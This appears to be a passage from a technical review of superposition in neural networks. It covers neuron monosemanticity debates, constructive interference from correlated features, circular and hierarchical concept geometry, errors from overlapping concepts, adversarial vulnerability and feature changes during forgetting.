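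One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows why the output matters. It adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by those inputs alone, the neuron looks clearly polysemantic, and an automatic description of the inputs that activate it doesn't mention the name.

The 1% figure is hard to reconcile with the sharing seen in some toy models, where a neuron raises an unrelated output and another neuron has to cancel it. But the figure includes only cases in which one neuron adds two concepts at the same time. It would leave out a neuron that added one concept when its activation was positive and an unrelated one when it was negative. A neuron that adds only one concept may still detect several kinds of input.

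Neurons may be useful even if they are not perfectly clean. A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), selected neurons by what activates them and what they write. These neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they steered the models' behaviour about as well as trained methods.

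### Replies to the neuron results

The most detailed published reply is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026). The group applied Goodfire's first test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, measuring how many neurons each model had to keep per token when the loss was allowed to rise by the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number kept rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons in total. The number kept also rose with size in the three other families of models that don't use a mixture of experts, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

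Goodfire's figure also looks less impressive for the whole model, because Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. With that expert included, inneratom-ai calculate that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. If one ranks the shared expert's neurons together with the others, the model needs 12% of them to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%.

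A neuron in a mixture-of-experts model can also look selective because the router sends its expert only a narrow range of text. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They have not run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends less on the token itself, so the explanation may not apply there.

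These measurements show that understanding what a large model does on one token could still mean following hundreds of thousands of neurons. They don't test whether individual neurons have several meanings, and inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% claim.

The choice of text could matter as well. In a short commentary without new experiments, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the descriptions would hold for random words, unusual tokens, patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, or attempts to bypass its safety training. Such inputs also matter for superposition because they may activate combinations of features that are rare in ordinary text, and shared neurons would fail on those combinations.

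### Overlap in the stream without overlap in the neurons

The two sets of results would fit together if models used superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. Linsefors (2026) argues for this view in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, at least for well-trained models at or near full capacity. One reason is that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. Another is that superposition in both places would cause too much interference, and the machinery to correct it would probably use more resources than the extra superposition saved.

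Linsefors also points to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026), which used a method called VPD to split a model's weights into simpler parts. The method found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons, whereas computation in superposition should need more parts than neurons. This is evidence against heavy sharing only if the method finds all the parts, including rarely used ones.

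The perturbation experiment counts slightly against this view, because it suggests that models correct some errors selectively. But the effect was small, and a network could need such correction simply because features overlap in the stream, even if each of its neurons had a single job. The toy networks that learned to share neurons don't settle the matter either. The best of them so far computed 100 functions with 50 neurons, and only when trained with an unusual loss.

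A model can also know more facts than it has neurons without superposition in the neurons, if each neuron has one meaning and the model stores each fact as a combination of them. A few thousand neurons can form an enormous number of combinations. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

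If most neurons do have one job, the case for overlap in the stream becomes stronger. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons and a stream of 5,376 dimensions, so the vectors its neurons write outnumber the dimensions by about 250 to 1. However, later layers can't be reading each neuron's output separately, because even the 286,000 neurons that the model needs on one token outnumber the dimensions by more than 50 to 1, and sparse recovery is impossible when more features are active than there are dimensions. Many neurons must therefore contribute to the same features, so we can't count the features in the stream by counting neurons, and nobody has measured how many distinct features remain once the neurons' outputs are added together.

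## Why do related concepts overlap differently from unrelated ones?

Features in real text often occur together, but most of the theory so far treats them as independent. Under that assumption, interference is noise, and the best arrangement keeps overlaps small or, with a ReLU, negative. When features do occur together, interference can help. A text that mentions Christmas is more likely than most to mention December, so interference from "December" usually pushes the reading of "Christmas" in the right direction.

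### Two features that usually occur together

Suppose again that two features share one dimension and each is active on 5% of inputs, always at strength 1. If they are independent, both are active on 0.25% of inputs. If instead each is active 90% of the time the other is, both are active on 4.5% of inputs, and each is active alone on 0.5%.

Opposite directions work poorly here because f₁ − f₂ is zero whenever both features are active, which is now the usual case. The network does better if it gives both features the same direction, with a length of about 0.71. The reading for each feature is then 0.5f₁ + 0.5f₂. When both features are active, each reading is exactly 1, with half of it coming from the other feature. When only one is active, both readings are 0.5.

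| Arrangement | Expected squared error, independent features | Expected squared error, features that usually co-occur |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite directions, ReLU readout | 0.005 | 0.09 |
| Same direction | 0.0475 | 0.005 |
| Drop one feature, output 0 for it | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The 0.5 that each feature gets from its partner is constructive interference. With a shared direction, the squared error is (f₁ − f₂)²/2, so the network makes errors only when the features differ. They differ on 1% of inputs, and on those the output doesn't show which of the two is active.

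Shi and colleagues give the general formula for the expected squared error of linear readouts. Let M be the table of dot products between readouts and feature directions, I the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and Σ the table of covariances between features. If the features have mean zero, the error is the trace of (M − I)Σ(M − I)ᵀ. Overlap therefore adds error only for patterns of features that vary in the data. If all the variation fits into d dimensions, linear readouts can be exact even when N is larger than d.

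### Correlated features in the 2022 toy models

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) also reports training its toy autoencoder on features that were not independent. In a correlated set, all features were active or inactive together, but their strengths varied independently. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature was active at a time.

When the network had to fit two pairs of features into two dimensions, it placed the features in each pair at right angles if they were correlated and in opposite directions if they were anticorrelated. In both cases, the strongest overlaps were between features that seldom or never occurred together. A larger network with ten dimensions and two correlated sets of ten features also placed the features within each set nearly at right angles, so the overlap was between the sets.

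Three correlated pairs don't all fit into two dimensions in this way, so the network put the members of each pair side by side. When the features were active on more than about 5% of inputs, it began to merge pairs, storing only the sum of each pair and losing the difference, as in the example above. By 25%, it had merged all three. At higher frequencies, the result matched principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the d directions along which the data vary most and discards the rest.

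Correlated features overlapped in these networks only when no better arrangement was available. One reason is that the two features in a pair varied in strength independently, so the difference between them mattered even when both were active. The data also had little shared structure beyond the pairs, whereas in text a single topic affects the frequency of hundreds of words.

### Superposition with real word statistics

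Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of autoencoder on about 1.6 million word lists from Wikipedia, a set-up they call bag-of-words superposition. The features are the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding common function words. Each input covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and a feature is 1 if its word appears anywhere in them and 0 otherwise. The true features are known, as in earlier toy models, but their correlations come from real text.

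Each feature's readout is again its own direction, so before the bias and the ReLU, the signal in its reading is |wᵢ|² fᵢ and the rest is interference. A linear autoencoder learns the same solution as PCA. If the data vary in no more than d directions, this reconstruction is exact, so the interference has to equal

(1 − |wᵢ|²) fᵢ

with all features measured from their averages. Interference supplies exactly the part of the signal that the feature's own direction leaves out. In the two-feature example, |wᵢ|² is 0.5 and the partner supplies the other 0.5.

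Real text fits this only approximately, so some interference remains that would make absent words look present. A passage about pop music in the 1960s, for example, might raise the reading for "Beatles" without mentioning the band. The network removes most such false positives with a negative bias and a ReLU. But the bias also lowers the output when the word does appear, and in an unusual context the surrounding words don't make up for the loss.

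To see how much a word's reading depends on context, the researchers compared its reading in real passages with its reading when it is the only word in the input. "Christmas" alone gets a reading of 0.2 instead of 1. "Beatles" alone gets almost nothing, but in real passages the network explains over half the variance of "Beatles" and of the band members' surnames. Interference improved the reading in 81% of the validation passages that contained "Christmas", 81% of those that contained "Beatles", and all of those that contained "mbar", a unit of air pressure that appears alongside words such as "barometric".

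In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder recovered at least half the variance of the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 words reached that level only with a nonlinear decoder, and more than half of the vocabulary apparently reached it with neither. Some frequent words may be easy to read because they have nearly a dimension to themselves, so 522 is not a count of the words that benefit from constructive interference. "Beatles", by contrast, relies on both its context and the ReLU.

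### Narrow layers and weight decay

Prieto and colleagues varied the width in a smaller experiment with 12 artificial features, one for each month. Neighbouring months tended to be active together. With fewer than 6 dimensions, the features' directions formed a circle, as they did in a linear autoencoder. With 6 to 10 dimensions, they formed opposite pairs like those of independent features. With 12, each feature had its own dimension.

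Weight decay also favours constructive interference. This common training technique continually shrinks the weights, which penalises the sum of their squares. If a network relies on the ReLU to remove interference, each feature needs a direction of length about 1, so the squared lengths add up to about N. In the PCA solution they add up to only d. In the two-feature example, opposite directions of length 1 have a total squared length of 2, while the shared direction needs only 1.

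The networks trained on Wikipedia behaved as this argument predicts. With 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clusters by meaning, such as verbs, proper names and sports. Science words formed a larger cluster, with medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology in separate parts of it. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay. Earlier work with sparse autoencoders had found similar clusters in language models.

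The network can place a word in the right cluster without storing it accurately. Words formed clusters by meaning even when the network explained less than 30% of their variance. The network had learned roughly what these words occur with, but not how to tell when each one was present.

These experiments may exaggerate how much constructive interference a language model can use. Each input covers 20 lines or paragraphs, and the researchers found that longer passages have stronger shared structure. They also found clusters and a circle of months in a small transformer, but had trained it to list all the words that had appeared so far. A language model has to predict the next token, which doesn't require remembering every word.

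### Circles of months

In Wikipedia, January occurs more often with February and December than with August. PCA on just the features for the 12 months arranges them in a circle, and the month directions in an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions form the same circle. No two of these directions are at right angles, but a linear decoder still recovers 98% of their variance. The direction for "Christmas" points towards the one for December, so December raises the reading for "Christmas", while the contributions of all 12 months together nearly cancel. The circle can therefore arise from compressing 12 separate yes-or-no features. This fits the evidence that the weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B consists of seven separate features.

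Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle mathematically for word embeddings. If Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j appear near each other and Pᵢ is the frequency of word i, training makes the dot product of their vectors approximately equal to

log(Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ))

as long as there are enough dimensions. This quantity is large when two words occur together more often than chance would predict. For months it depends mainly on the number of months between them, so moving every month forward by one leaves the table of dot products unchanged. The principal components of such a table are waves around the year. The two slowest waves, a sine and a cosine that each repeat once a year, are the strongest and place the months on a circle.

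Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from their Wikipedia statistics and computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words. The months, excluding May because it is ambiguous, still formed a circle in the right order. The other words carried enough information about the seasons, since "ski" occurs more often near "December" and "beach" near "August". When the researchers used only the months and a handful of other words, seasonal words restored the circle, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" did not.

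Some circles form because the network needs them for a calculation, not because concepts occur together. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers from 0 to 112, with sums wrapping back to 0 after 112. Each pair of numbers appeared only once, so no numbers were correlated, but the network still arranged them in circles because it needed their sines and cosines for the addition. Another network learned the relative positions of 1,000 American cities and represented their coordinates. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the dimensions that held the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed only those dimensions.

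They call such features value-coding because a direction encodes a quantity, unlike presence-coding features, which indicate whether something is there. A circle in a language model could come from either kind. Engels and colleagues showed that models use the weekday circle for arithmetic, but a model could use a circle even if it first arose from compression.

### Trees of concepts

Many concepts form hierarchies: an owl is a bird, and a bird is an animal. Nava and Wyart (2026) apply the same theory to these hierarchies in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They use WordNet, a database that links words to more general ones, and show that co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words. In their fit for organisms, each step reduces the co-occurrence measure to about 29% of its previous value.

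From this they prove how the embeddings should be arranged in a tree where every branch splits in two. The first principal component has the same sign for every word. The next is positive for animals and negative for plants, or the reverse, and later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. The proof uses the tree's symmetry. Swapping the two branches below any word changes no distances, so if a pattern has opposite signs on the two branches, their contributions cancel for every word outside them. Splits higher in the tree involve more words and account for more of the variance.

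The researchers tested these predictions on many small trees of 15 words, using embeddings computed from co-occurrence and the output vectors of Google's Gemma 2B. Both matched the theory much better than they did with the words shuffled. Kiho Park and colleagues had earlier found that the difference between a specific concept's vector and its parent's is nearly perpendicular to the parent's vector. Their explanation was that changing "bird" to "fish" should leave "animal" unchanged. Nava and Wyart get nearly the same angles from co-occurrence alone, so the pattern is not evidence of a special mechanism for hierarchies, though models may still use this geometry.

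In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing a model's representation of a concept hierarchy affects its predictions. They studied four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and five domains: locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. For each domain and level of the hierarchy, they estimated a linear map from a concept's activation to that of its parent. They then inverted the map to get a direction for each parent, such as "part of Germany". They tested each model only on facts it already knew.

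In Llama 3.1 8B, these directions identified the correct parent 75% of the time. Subtracting the current parent's direction and adding another parent's made the model prefer the new parent in 56% of cases, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same size. In Qwen3 14B, the directions identified the parents of organisms with 80% accuracy but changed the model's predictions in only 12% of cases.

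Related concepts also shared more of the space than unrelated ones. The maps for different levels of one domain used similar dimensions, while those for different domains used largely different ones. Directions learned in one domain could often identify parents in another, but they were much worse at changing the model's predictions there. Yet the arrangement of concepts was similar from one domain to another. On a measure of how a cloud of points forms clusters and loops, two domains were 1.88 apart on average, compared with 4.87 between a domain and random vectors or ordinary text.

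### Adjectives with shared meaning

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, compared overlaps in models with human judgements from a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated 360 words on scales such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly. To find a direction for each of 32 scales, they took ten pairs of opposites, subtracted the model's activation for one word in each pair from its activation for the other, and averaged the differences.

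Across the 32 scales, the positions of the 360 words along these directions correlated with the human ratings at between 0.3 and somewhat over 0.8. The more strongly people's ratings on two scales correlated, the more the directions for those scales overlapped. Three principal components explained over 45% of the variance among the 32 directions in Llama 3.2 3B and over 33% in Llama 3.1 70B. If the directions had all been at right angles, any three components would have explained only 9%. Pushing a word along one direction also changed the model's ratings on the scales whose directions overlapped with it.

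The researchers constructed each of these directions by averaging, so each may contain several features. "Beautiful" and "kind" both express approval, so their directions would overlap if both contained a feature for "good", even if all the model's underlying features were at right angles to each other. Overlap between concepts is therefore not necessarily superposition.

### A cost of limited room or a way to share information?

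The idea that overlap can be useful long predates the work on superposition. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, wrote that a network could prevent interference altogether by using patterns at right angles, but would then lose the ability to generalise automatically. They reserved "interference" for the harmful effects that arise when a network must remember unrelated items.

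They give the example of a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. Suppose that a readout v predicts whether an animal likes onions, and that training on chimpanzees adds a small multiple η of their direction to v. The reading for gorillas then changes by

η (w_chimpanzee · w_gorilla)

When a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, its response to gorillas changes too. If the vectors for the two species have length 1 and a dot product of 0.8, the response to gorillas changes by 80% as much as the response to chimpanzees. For an unrelated concept with a dot product of 0.02, the figure is 2%. Hinton and colleagues suggest dividing each ape's pattern into a part that all apes share and a part specific to the species. If the network later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, training removes the association with liking onions from the shared part and leaves it in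 the part specific to chimpanzees.

Ivanov and colleagues make a similar distinction for superposition. Incidental interference is overlap between unrelated features, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, which can share dimensions because they rarely occur together. Structural interference is overlap that reflects a relationship between features, such as the days of the week. Their example of structural interference places rock, paper and scissors at the corners of a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails in opposite directions perpendicular to that plane.

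The shape of an arrangement doesn't show whether the overlapping concepts are related. The toy autoencoder places three unrelated sparse features in the same triangle as three related ones, and two in the same opposite pair. To tell the two cases apart, one has to compare the arrangement with the data, as Prieto and colleagues did for the months, or check whether it recurs across training runs or models. In the toy networks of Olah and colleagues, interference between independent features depended on the random starting point. By contrast, the circle of months appears in word embeddings, in models that embed whole texts and in large language models, so it must come from the text or the task.

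Changing the width would help show whether related concepts overlap only because the model lacks room. In the autoencoders, related features moved closer to right angles as the layers became wider, because the task was to reproduce every feature separately. But in the theory of word embeddings, related words overlap regardless of the number of dimensions, because training sets their dot products to match their co-occurrence. Related concepts in a language model might also keep their overlap as width increases, since words with similar uses should often lead to similar predictions.

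The two Llama models that Kozlowski and Boutyline studied have widths of 3,072 and 8,192. The drop from 45% to 33% suggests that the scales overlap somewhat less in the wider model, but 33% is still far above 9%. This suggests that lack of room is not the only cause, but the evidence is weak because the models also differ in depth and training. A better test would be to train models of several widths on the same text and measure overlaps between the same concepts in each.

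Even overlap that persists in wide models might be a by-product of the text's statistics and not help the model. To show that it helps, researchers would have to reduce the overlap between related concepts without removing either one, then test whether the model generalises less well from one to the other. The results of Sakata and colleagues tentatively suggest that it would. When they edited Llama 3.1 8B to place the city of Tiberias in Morocco instead of Israel, the model also favoured Northern Africa over Western Asia as the city's region, and Africa over Asia as its continent. Among edits that should have changed a place's continent, 63% did.

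## When does overlap between concepts cause errors?

Overlap causes errors when a change to one concept should not affect another, or when a model has to tell apart two concepts that are active together. In the Tiberias example, overlap helped, because changing the city's country to Morocco also changed its region and continent to match.

### Combining concepts

A model may know who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born, yet give the wrong birth year for "the person who wrote *1984*". *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this error is more likely when the model represents the two pieces of knowledge in similar directions. If so, researchers could find a model's weak points by measuring the angles between these directions, without testing every combination of facts.

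Similar directions can cause trouble even when a readout cancels the interference between them. The readout (1, −0.75) removed tennis from the reading of French in the opening example, but its length is 1.25, so it magnifies random errors in the activation by 25%. For two directions of length 1 with dot product c, the shortest readout that gets one feature right and ignores the other has length

1/√(1 − c²)

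which is 2.3 at c = 0.9. The closer the directions, the less noise the reading can tolerate.

Lu and colleagues first tested the idea on SCAN, an artificial task in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. They trained 24 small transformers, with widths from 8 to 64, on between 4% and 80% of the distinct commands. To measure overlap in each new command, they computed the cosine similarities between the average activations for its words. In every network that got between 20% and 99% of commands right, commands with more overlap tended to fail more often.

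They then tested Llama-3.2-3B on two-step questions like the one about Orwell, keeping only those where the model could answer both steps separately. They also asked it for facts in ten languages, and compared the activation for the English version of each question with the main directions along which activations for text in the target language vary.

| Task | Correlation between overlap and a correct answer |
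|---|---|
| SCAN commands | −0.28 to +0.05, depending on the network |
| Two-step questions | −0.21 |
| Facts in ten languages | −0.29 (Dutch) to −0.08 (Chinese) |

The few positive values for SCAN come from networks that made almost no errors. For two-step questions, the correlation strengthens to −0.855 when Lu and colleagues group the questions by overlap and compare the groups' accuracies, because grouping averages out everything else that makes a question hard. Across individual questions, overlap accounts for only about 4% of the variation in whether the answer is right.

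The predictions are still good enough to help choose test questions. Lu and colleagues ranked the factual questions by overlap and scored the ranking on how well it put failures first. A random ranking would get a score equal to the model's failure rate. The overlap ranking scored 0.42 in Dutch, where the failure rate was 0.22, but only 0.77 in Korean, where the failure rate was 0.71.

The result for two-step questions also depends on a correction. Activations cluster by type of question, so Lu and colleagues subtracted each cluster's average before measuring angles. Without this step, the correlation was +0.18, meaning that answers were more often correct when overlap was greater. The correction seems reasonable because the expected trend appeared within pairs of clusters even without it. But the researchers identified the clusters by inspection, and anyone applying the method to a new task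 would have to do the same.

### Does the angle cause the failure?

None of these experiments changed the overlap while keeping the model's knowledge the same, so something else could cause both the overlap and the errors. In SCAN, an obvious candidate is the amount of training data, because networks that saw more of the commands represented the words in directions closer to right angles and also made fewer errors. SCAN has only 13 command words, so a network with 64 dimensions has room to keep them all at right angles. The words probably overlap in the wider networks because of limited training data, not a lack of room.

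Some errors in SCAN had a different source. In the shortest commands, the networks often confused one operator with another, such as by jumping three times for "jump twice". Overlap between "jump" and "twice" doesn't explain this mistake, but overlap between "twice" and "thrice" might. The measure misses that overlap because it covers only words that appear in the command.

There is a theoretical reason to expect overlap between concepts to cause errors. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) considers linear readouts that learn from a few combinations of concepts and must then work on all of them. The readouts must also give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations they learned from. For concepts with two values each, the paper proves that under these requirements the activation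 must be a sum of one part per concept, and different concepts must vary in directions at right angles to each other.

This ideal rules out superposition. A language model could come close to it only for small groups of concepts, and may not need to, because it has nonlinear layers and sees far more combinations in training. Uselis and colleagues found that image models such as CLIP were more accurate on new combinations when their representations were closer to the ideal, but this is again a correlation. The angle is therefore a useful warning sign, but we don't yet know whether it causes the failures.

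### Changing one concept

Experiments that edit a model's representations give more direct evidence. Moving a representation a distance s along a direction u changes its reading along a direction v by s(u · v), so an edit should affect other concepts in proportion to their overlap with the one it targets.

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) tested this in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, using the input embeddings of Google's Gemma 3 models. They built directions for 28 scales, such as beautiful–ugly and kind–cruel, from pairs of opposites. They then moved a word's embedding along one direction by 35% of its length, rescaled it to its original length and asked the model about the other scales. For example, after moving "winter" towards "beautiful", they asked whether the model associated winter more with "kind" or "cruel".

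The side effects grew roughly in proportion to the cosine similarity between the two directions. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the most closely aligned pairs shifted the probability of the answer by about 10 percentage points on average. The effects were smaller but still clear in the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models. The pattern was similar but somewhat weaker in Llama and Qwen models.

Many pairs of scales in the 12-billion-parameter model had cosine similarities between 0.1 and 0.3, so some of these side effects are hard to avoid. One remedy is to subtract the part of u that lies along v. With an overlap of 0.3, the remaining step produces 1 − 0.3² = 91% of the intended change in the reading along u and does not change the reading along v. Protecting one other concept therefore weakens the edit only slightly, but protecting many can remove much of it.

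Removing the overlap between concepts can also remove part of their meaning. When Kozlowski and colleagues removed the correlations between the dimensions of an embedding space, the words' positions on the scales matched human ratings about 20% less well. People who find something beautiful also tend to rate it as kind, so if changing the beauty of "winter" also changes its kindness, that is an error only if the editor wanted to change beauty alone. The same overlap can produce constructive interference.

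Sometimes two concepts overlap too much to be separated. Shi and colleagues describe a study of a model of clinical recordings in which researchers could not suppress the model's representation of a patient's age without affecting its representation of signs of disease, or the reverse.

The linear rule also becomes less reliable as the edit gets larger and passes through more layers. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) describes steering two reasoning models along directions for mathematical concepts. Each model wrote text under steering, then reread it without steering while the researchers measured which concepts were active. In texts about a specific concept, steering towards a more general one moved the general concept's reading more than those of related concepts on average, and much more than those of unrelated concepts. Yet the general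 concept's median rank among 136 concepts was only 17th to 48th, so many others moved more. Strong steering in the opposite direction raised the readings of all concepts, although the linear rule predicts a fall in the target's reading.

### Many small changes at once

Image classifiers can misidentify a picture after changes too small for people to notice. Such pictures are called adversarial examples, and superposition is one possible explanation for them. In the toy autoencoder, the reading for the first feature is a weighted sum of all input features. Elhage and colleagues describe its weights as (1, 0, 0, 0, …) without superposition and roughly (1, ε, −ε, ε, …) with it. Normally only a few features are active, so the small ε terms add little. But if a perturbation slightly changes many features at once, each in the right direction, these terms can add up and distort the reading.

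Feature capacity determines how much they can add. For directions of length 1, a perturbation of length η can change the reading of feature i, before the bias and the ReLU, by at most

η √(Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²) = η/√Cᵢ

A perturbation of length η can change the reading of a feature with its own dimension by at most η. The limit rises to 2.2η for a feature with a capacity of 1/5, and to about 16η in the earlier example with a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions. In that example, changing each feature by around 0.0001 gives a perturbation of length 0.1, which could raise the reading of an absent feature from 0 to about 1.6, more than if the feature were fully active. Real inputs allow much less control, because nobody can adjust a million features independently.

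Elhage and colleagues measured the effect with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. The error these perturbations could cause more than tripled as superposition formed, closely following the number of features per dimension. This fits the formula, in which the squared change in a reading grows as 1/Cᵢ.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) found the same trend with 100 features in 20 dimensions and a different way of choosing perturbations. Vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs. This may be because each feature then has only one partner that can interfere with it, and the interference is negative.

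Both experiments increased superposition by making features rarer, which also changes the inputs. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied the number of classes and dimensions instead. Their toy classifier receives evidence for several classes and must pick the one with the most. The correct answer is easy to recalculate after a perturbation, so they could tell whether the network's answer was wrong. With as many dimensions as classes, the class directions settled at right angles, and none of 1,000 attempts to cause an error succeeded, because any perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the correct one.

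With more classes than dimensions, accuracy on perturbed inputs fell quickly:

| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Accuracy with 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

With one class per dimension, accuracy is below 100% even though no attempt succeeded in the other test, perhaps because the accuracy figures include inputs that the network got wrong anyway. More classes also make the task harder, so overlap may not explain the whole decline. Stevinson and colleagues avoided this problem in a further control by forcing one class direction to stay at right angles to the rest. Perturbations aimed at the other classes then left that class's inputs unchanged.

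These results show that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is the usual cause. The researchers also trained image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output. When this layer had two dimensions for ten classes, the overlaps between class directions had a correlation of 0.89 with a perturbation's effects on classes other than the original and the target. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. But according to Shi and colleagues, resistance to perturbations stayed low at every width, so these classifiers must have other weaknesses too.

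### Why robust training reduces superposition

Developers can make a network more robust by including perturbed inputs in its training. In the toy models of Gorton and Lewis, this also reduced the number of features per dimension. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, looked at which features such networks drop. The inputs had 30 strong features, with values up to 6, and 70 weak ones, with values up to 0.2. At each of four levels of sparsity, the robustly trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. At the two sparsest levels, a network with ordinary training kept all 100.

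Dropping a weak feature adds little to the loss. If the network keeps it, a perturbation can change its value and act through its overlap with other features. But the experiment made it very likely that the network would drop weak features. The perturbations had a length of roughly 1, which is a tenth of the average input's length and five times the highest value of a weak feature. Elimadi also chose sparsity levels at which robust training was already known to drop more features. Making the weak and strong features closer in strength would better test whether overlap itself influences which features survive.

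Evidence from larger networks is indirect. Gorton and Lewis found that, with the same number of active latents, sparse autoencoders reconstructed an image classifier's activations more accurately when the classifier had been robustly trained. They interpret this as a sign of less superposition, but the activations could have become simpler in some other way. An entropy-based count also sometimes rises under robust training.

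### Related concepts and chance overlap

Editing one concept mainly affects related concepts. In 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically overlap by about 0.016, so an edit to one changes the reading of the other by less than 2% of the intended change. For the related scales in Gemma, the figure was often 10 to 30%. Chance overlap is too small to explain why a model fails to combine two particular concepts. At an overlap of 0.016, the readout vector that separates them has a length barely above 1, so it hardly amplifies noise. If overlap causes such failures, it must come from shared meaning, similar contexts or too little training on the difference between the concepts.

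Chance overlap can cause errors when many features change together. A perturbation that exploits this overlap should work only on the network it was made for. Stevinson and colleagues found that when features were independent, perturbations carried over between separately trained toy networks only 5% of the time. When neighbouring classes tended to be active together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and perturbations carried over 98% of the time. Their image classifiers also developed similar overlaps in every training run, with "cat" close to "dog", so perturbations of these classifiers relied largely on related classes.

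In a language model, though, chance overlap could cause more total error than overlap between related features. With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the squared chance overlaps with one feature add up to about 244, while a hundred related features with overlaps of 0.3 contribute only 9. But chance overlap can cause the larger error only if an input changes a vast number of features in the right directions, and nobody has measured how close real text can come to doing that.

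## What happens to old features when a network learns a new task?

Training on a new task moves the feature directions, which stayed fixed in the examples so far while the inputs or activations changed. A readout that worked for an old task may then give wrong values. If the old ability largely disappears, researchers call the loss catastrophic forgetting. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) breaks forgetting down into changes to individual features, using a toy model in which every feature is known.

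### Rotation, fading and readout misalignment

A feature direction can rotate, change length, or both. If it rotates towards another feature's direction, the two overlap more. Masip and colleagues call it "fading" when the direction shrinks. Either change can also cause readout misalignment, where the activation still represents the feature but the old readout no longer gives the right value.

Overlap and fading can destroy information. If the directions for French and tennis rotate until they coincide, the activation contains only the sum of the two features, and no later layer can recover how much of it came from French. If the French direction instead shrinks to zero, the activation contains nothing about French. The network would have to relearn the feature from examples.

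Misalignment alone can be repaired. Rotating all feature directions together, as in the earlier 45-degree example, doesn't change their overlaps or capacities. The old readouts then give wrong values, but rotating them the same way makes every reading correct again.

Partial fading does harm only if the feature overlaps with others, because compensating for the fading amplifies their interference. If a feature's direction shrinks to half its length, the readout must be twice as long to recover the same signal, which also doubles the interference. In the earlier example with 50 active features in 4,096 dimensions, interference would rise from about 0.11 of the signal to 0.22.

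Partial overlap also doesn't always prevent a perfect linear readout. Masip and colleagues write that such a readout requires a feature to be at right angles to all others, but the readout (1, −0.75) recovered French exactly even though French overlaps with tennis. Once there are more features than dimensions, not every feature can have such a readout.

In image classifiers, much apparent forgetting is misalignment between the output layer and features the network still has. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, trained networks on a series of tasks and then fitted a new linear classifier to the activations of the last hidden layer. The new classifier was much more accurate on old tasks than the network's own output layer. Networks pretrained on other images lost almost none of this recoverable information.

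### How a training step moves a feature

In the feature-reader model of Masip and colleagues, the activation h is the usual sum of feature directions wᵢ weighted by feature values fᵢ. A readout v turns h into a prediction ŷ = v · h, and training reduces the squared difference between ŷ and the correct answer y. Each new task gets its own readout, but all tasks share the feature directions.

Moving wᵢ by a small vector changes the prediction by fᵢ times the dot product of v with that vector. A movement of a given length therefore has the largest effect if it is along v, and this is the direction in which gradient descent moves every active feature. The distance depends on the prediction error and on how active the feature is:

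change in wᵢ = −η × (average of (ŷ − y)fᵢ) × v

Here η is the step size, and the average is over the new task's inputs. The same reasoning applies to the readout, which moves along the directions of the active features.

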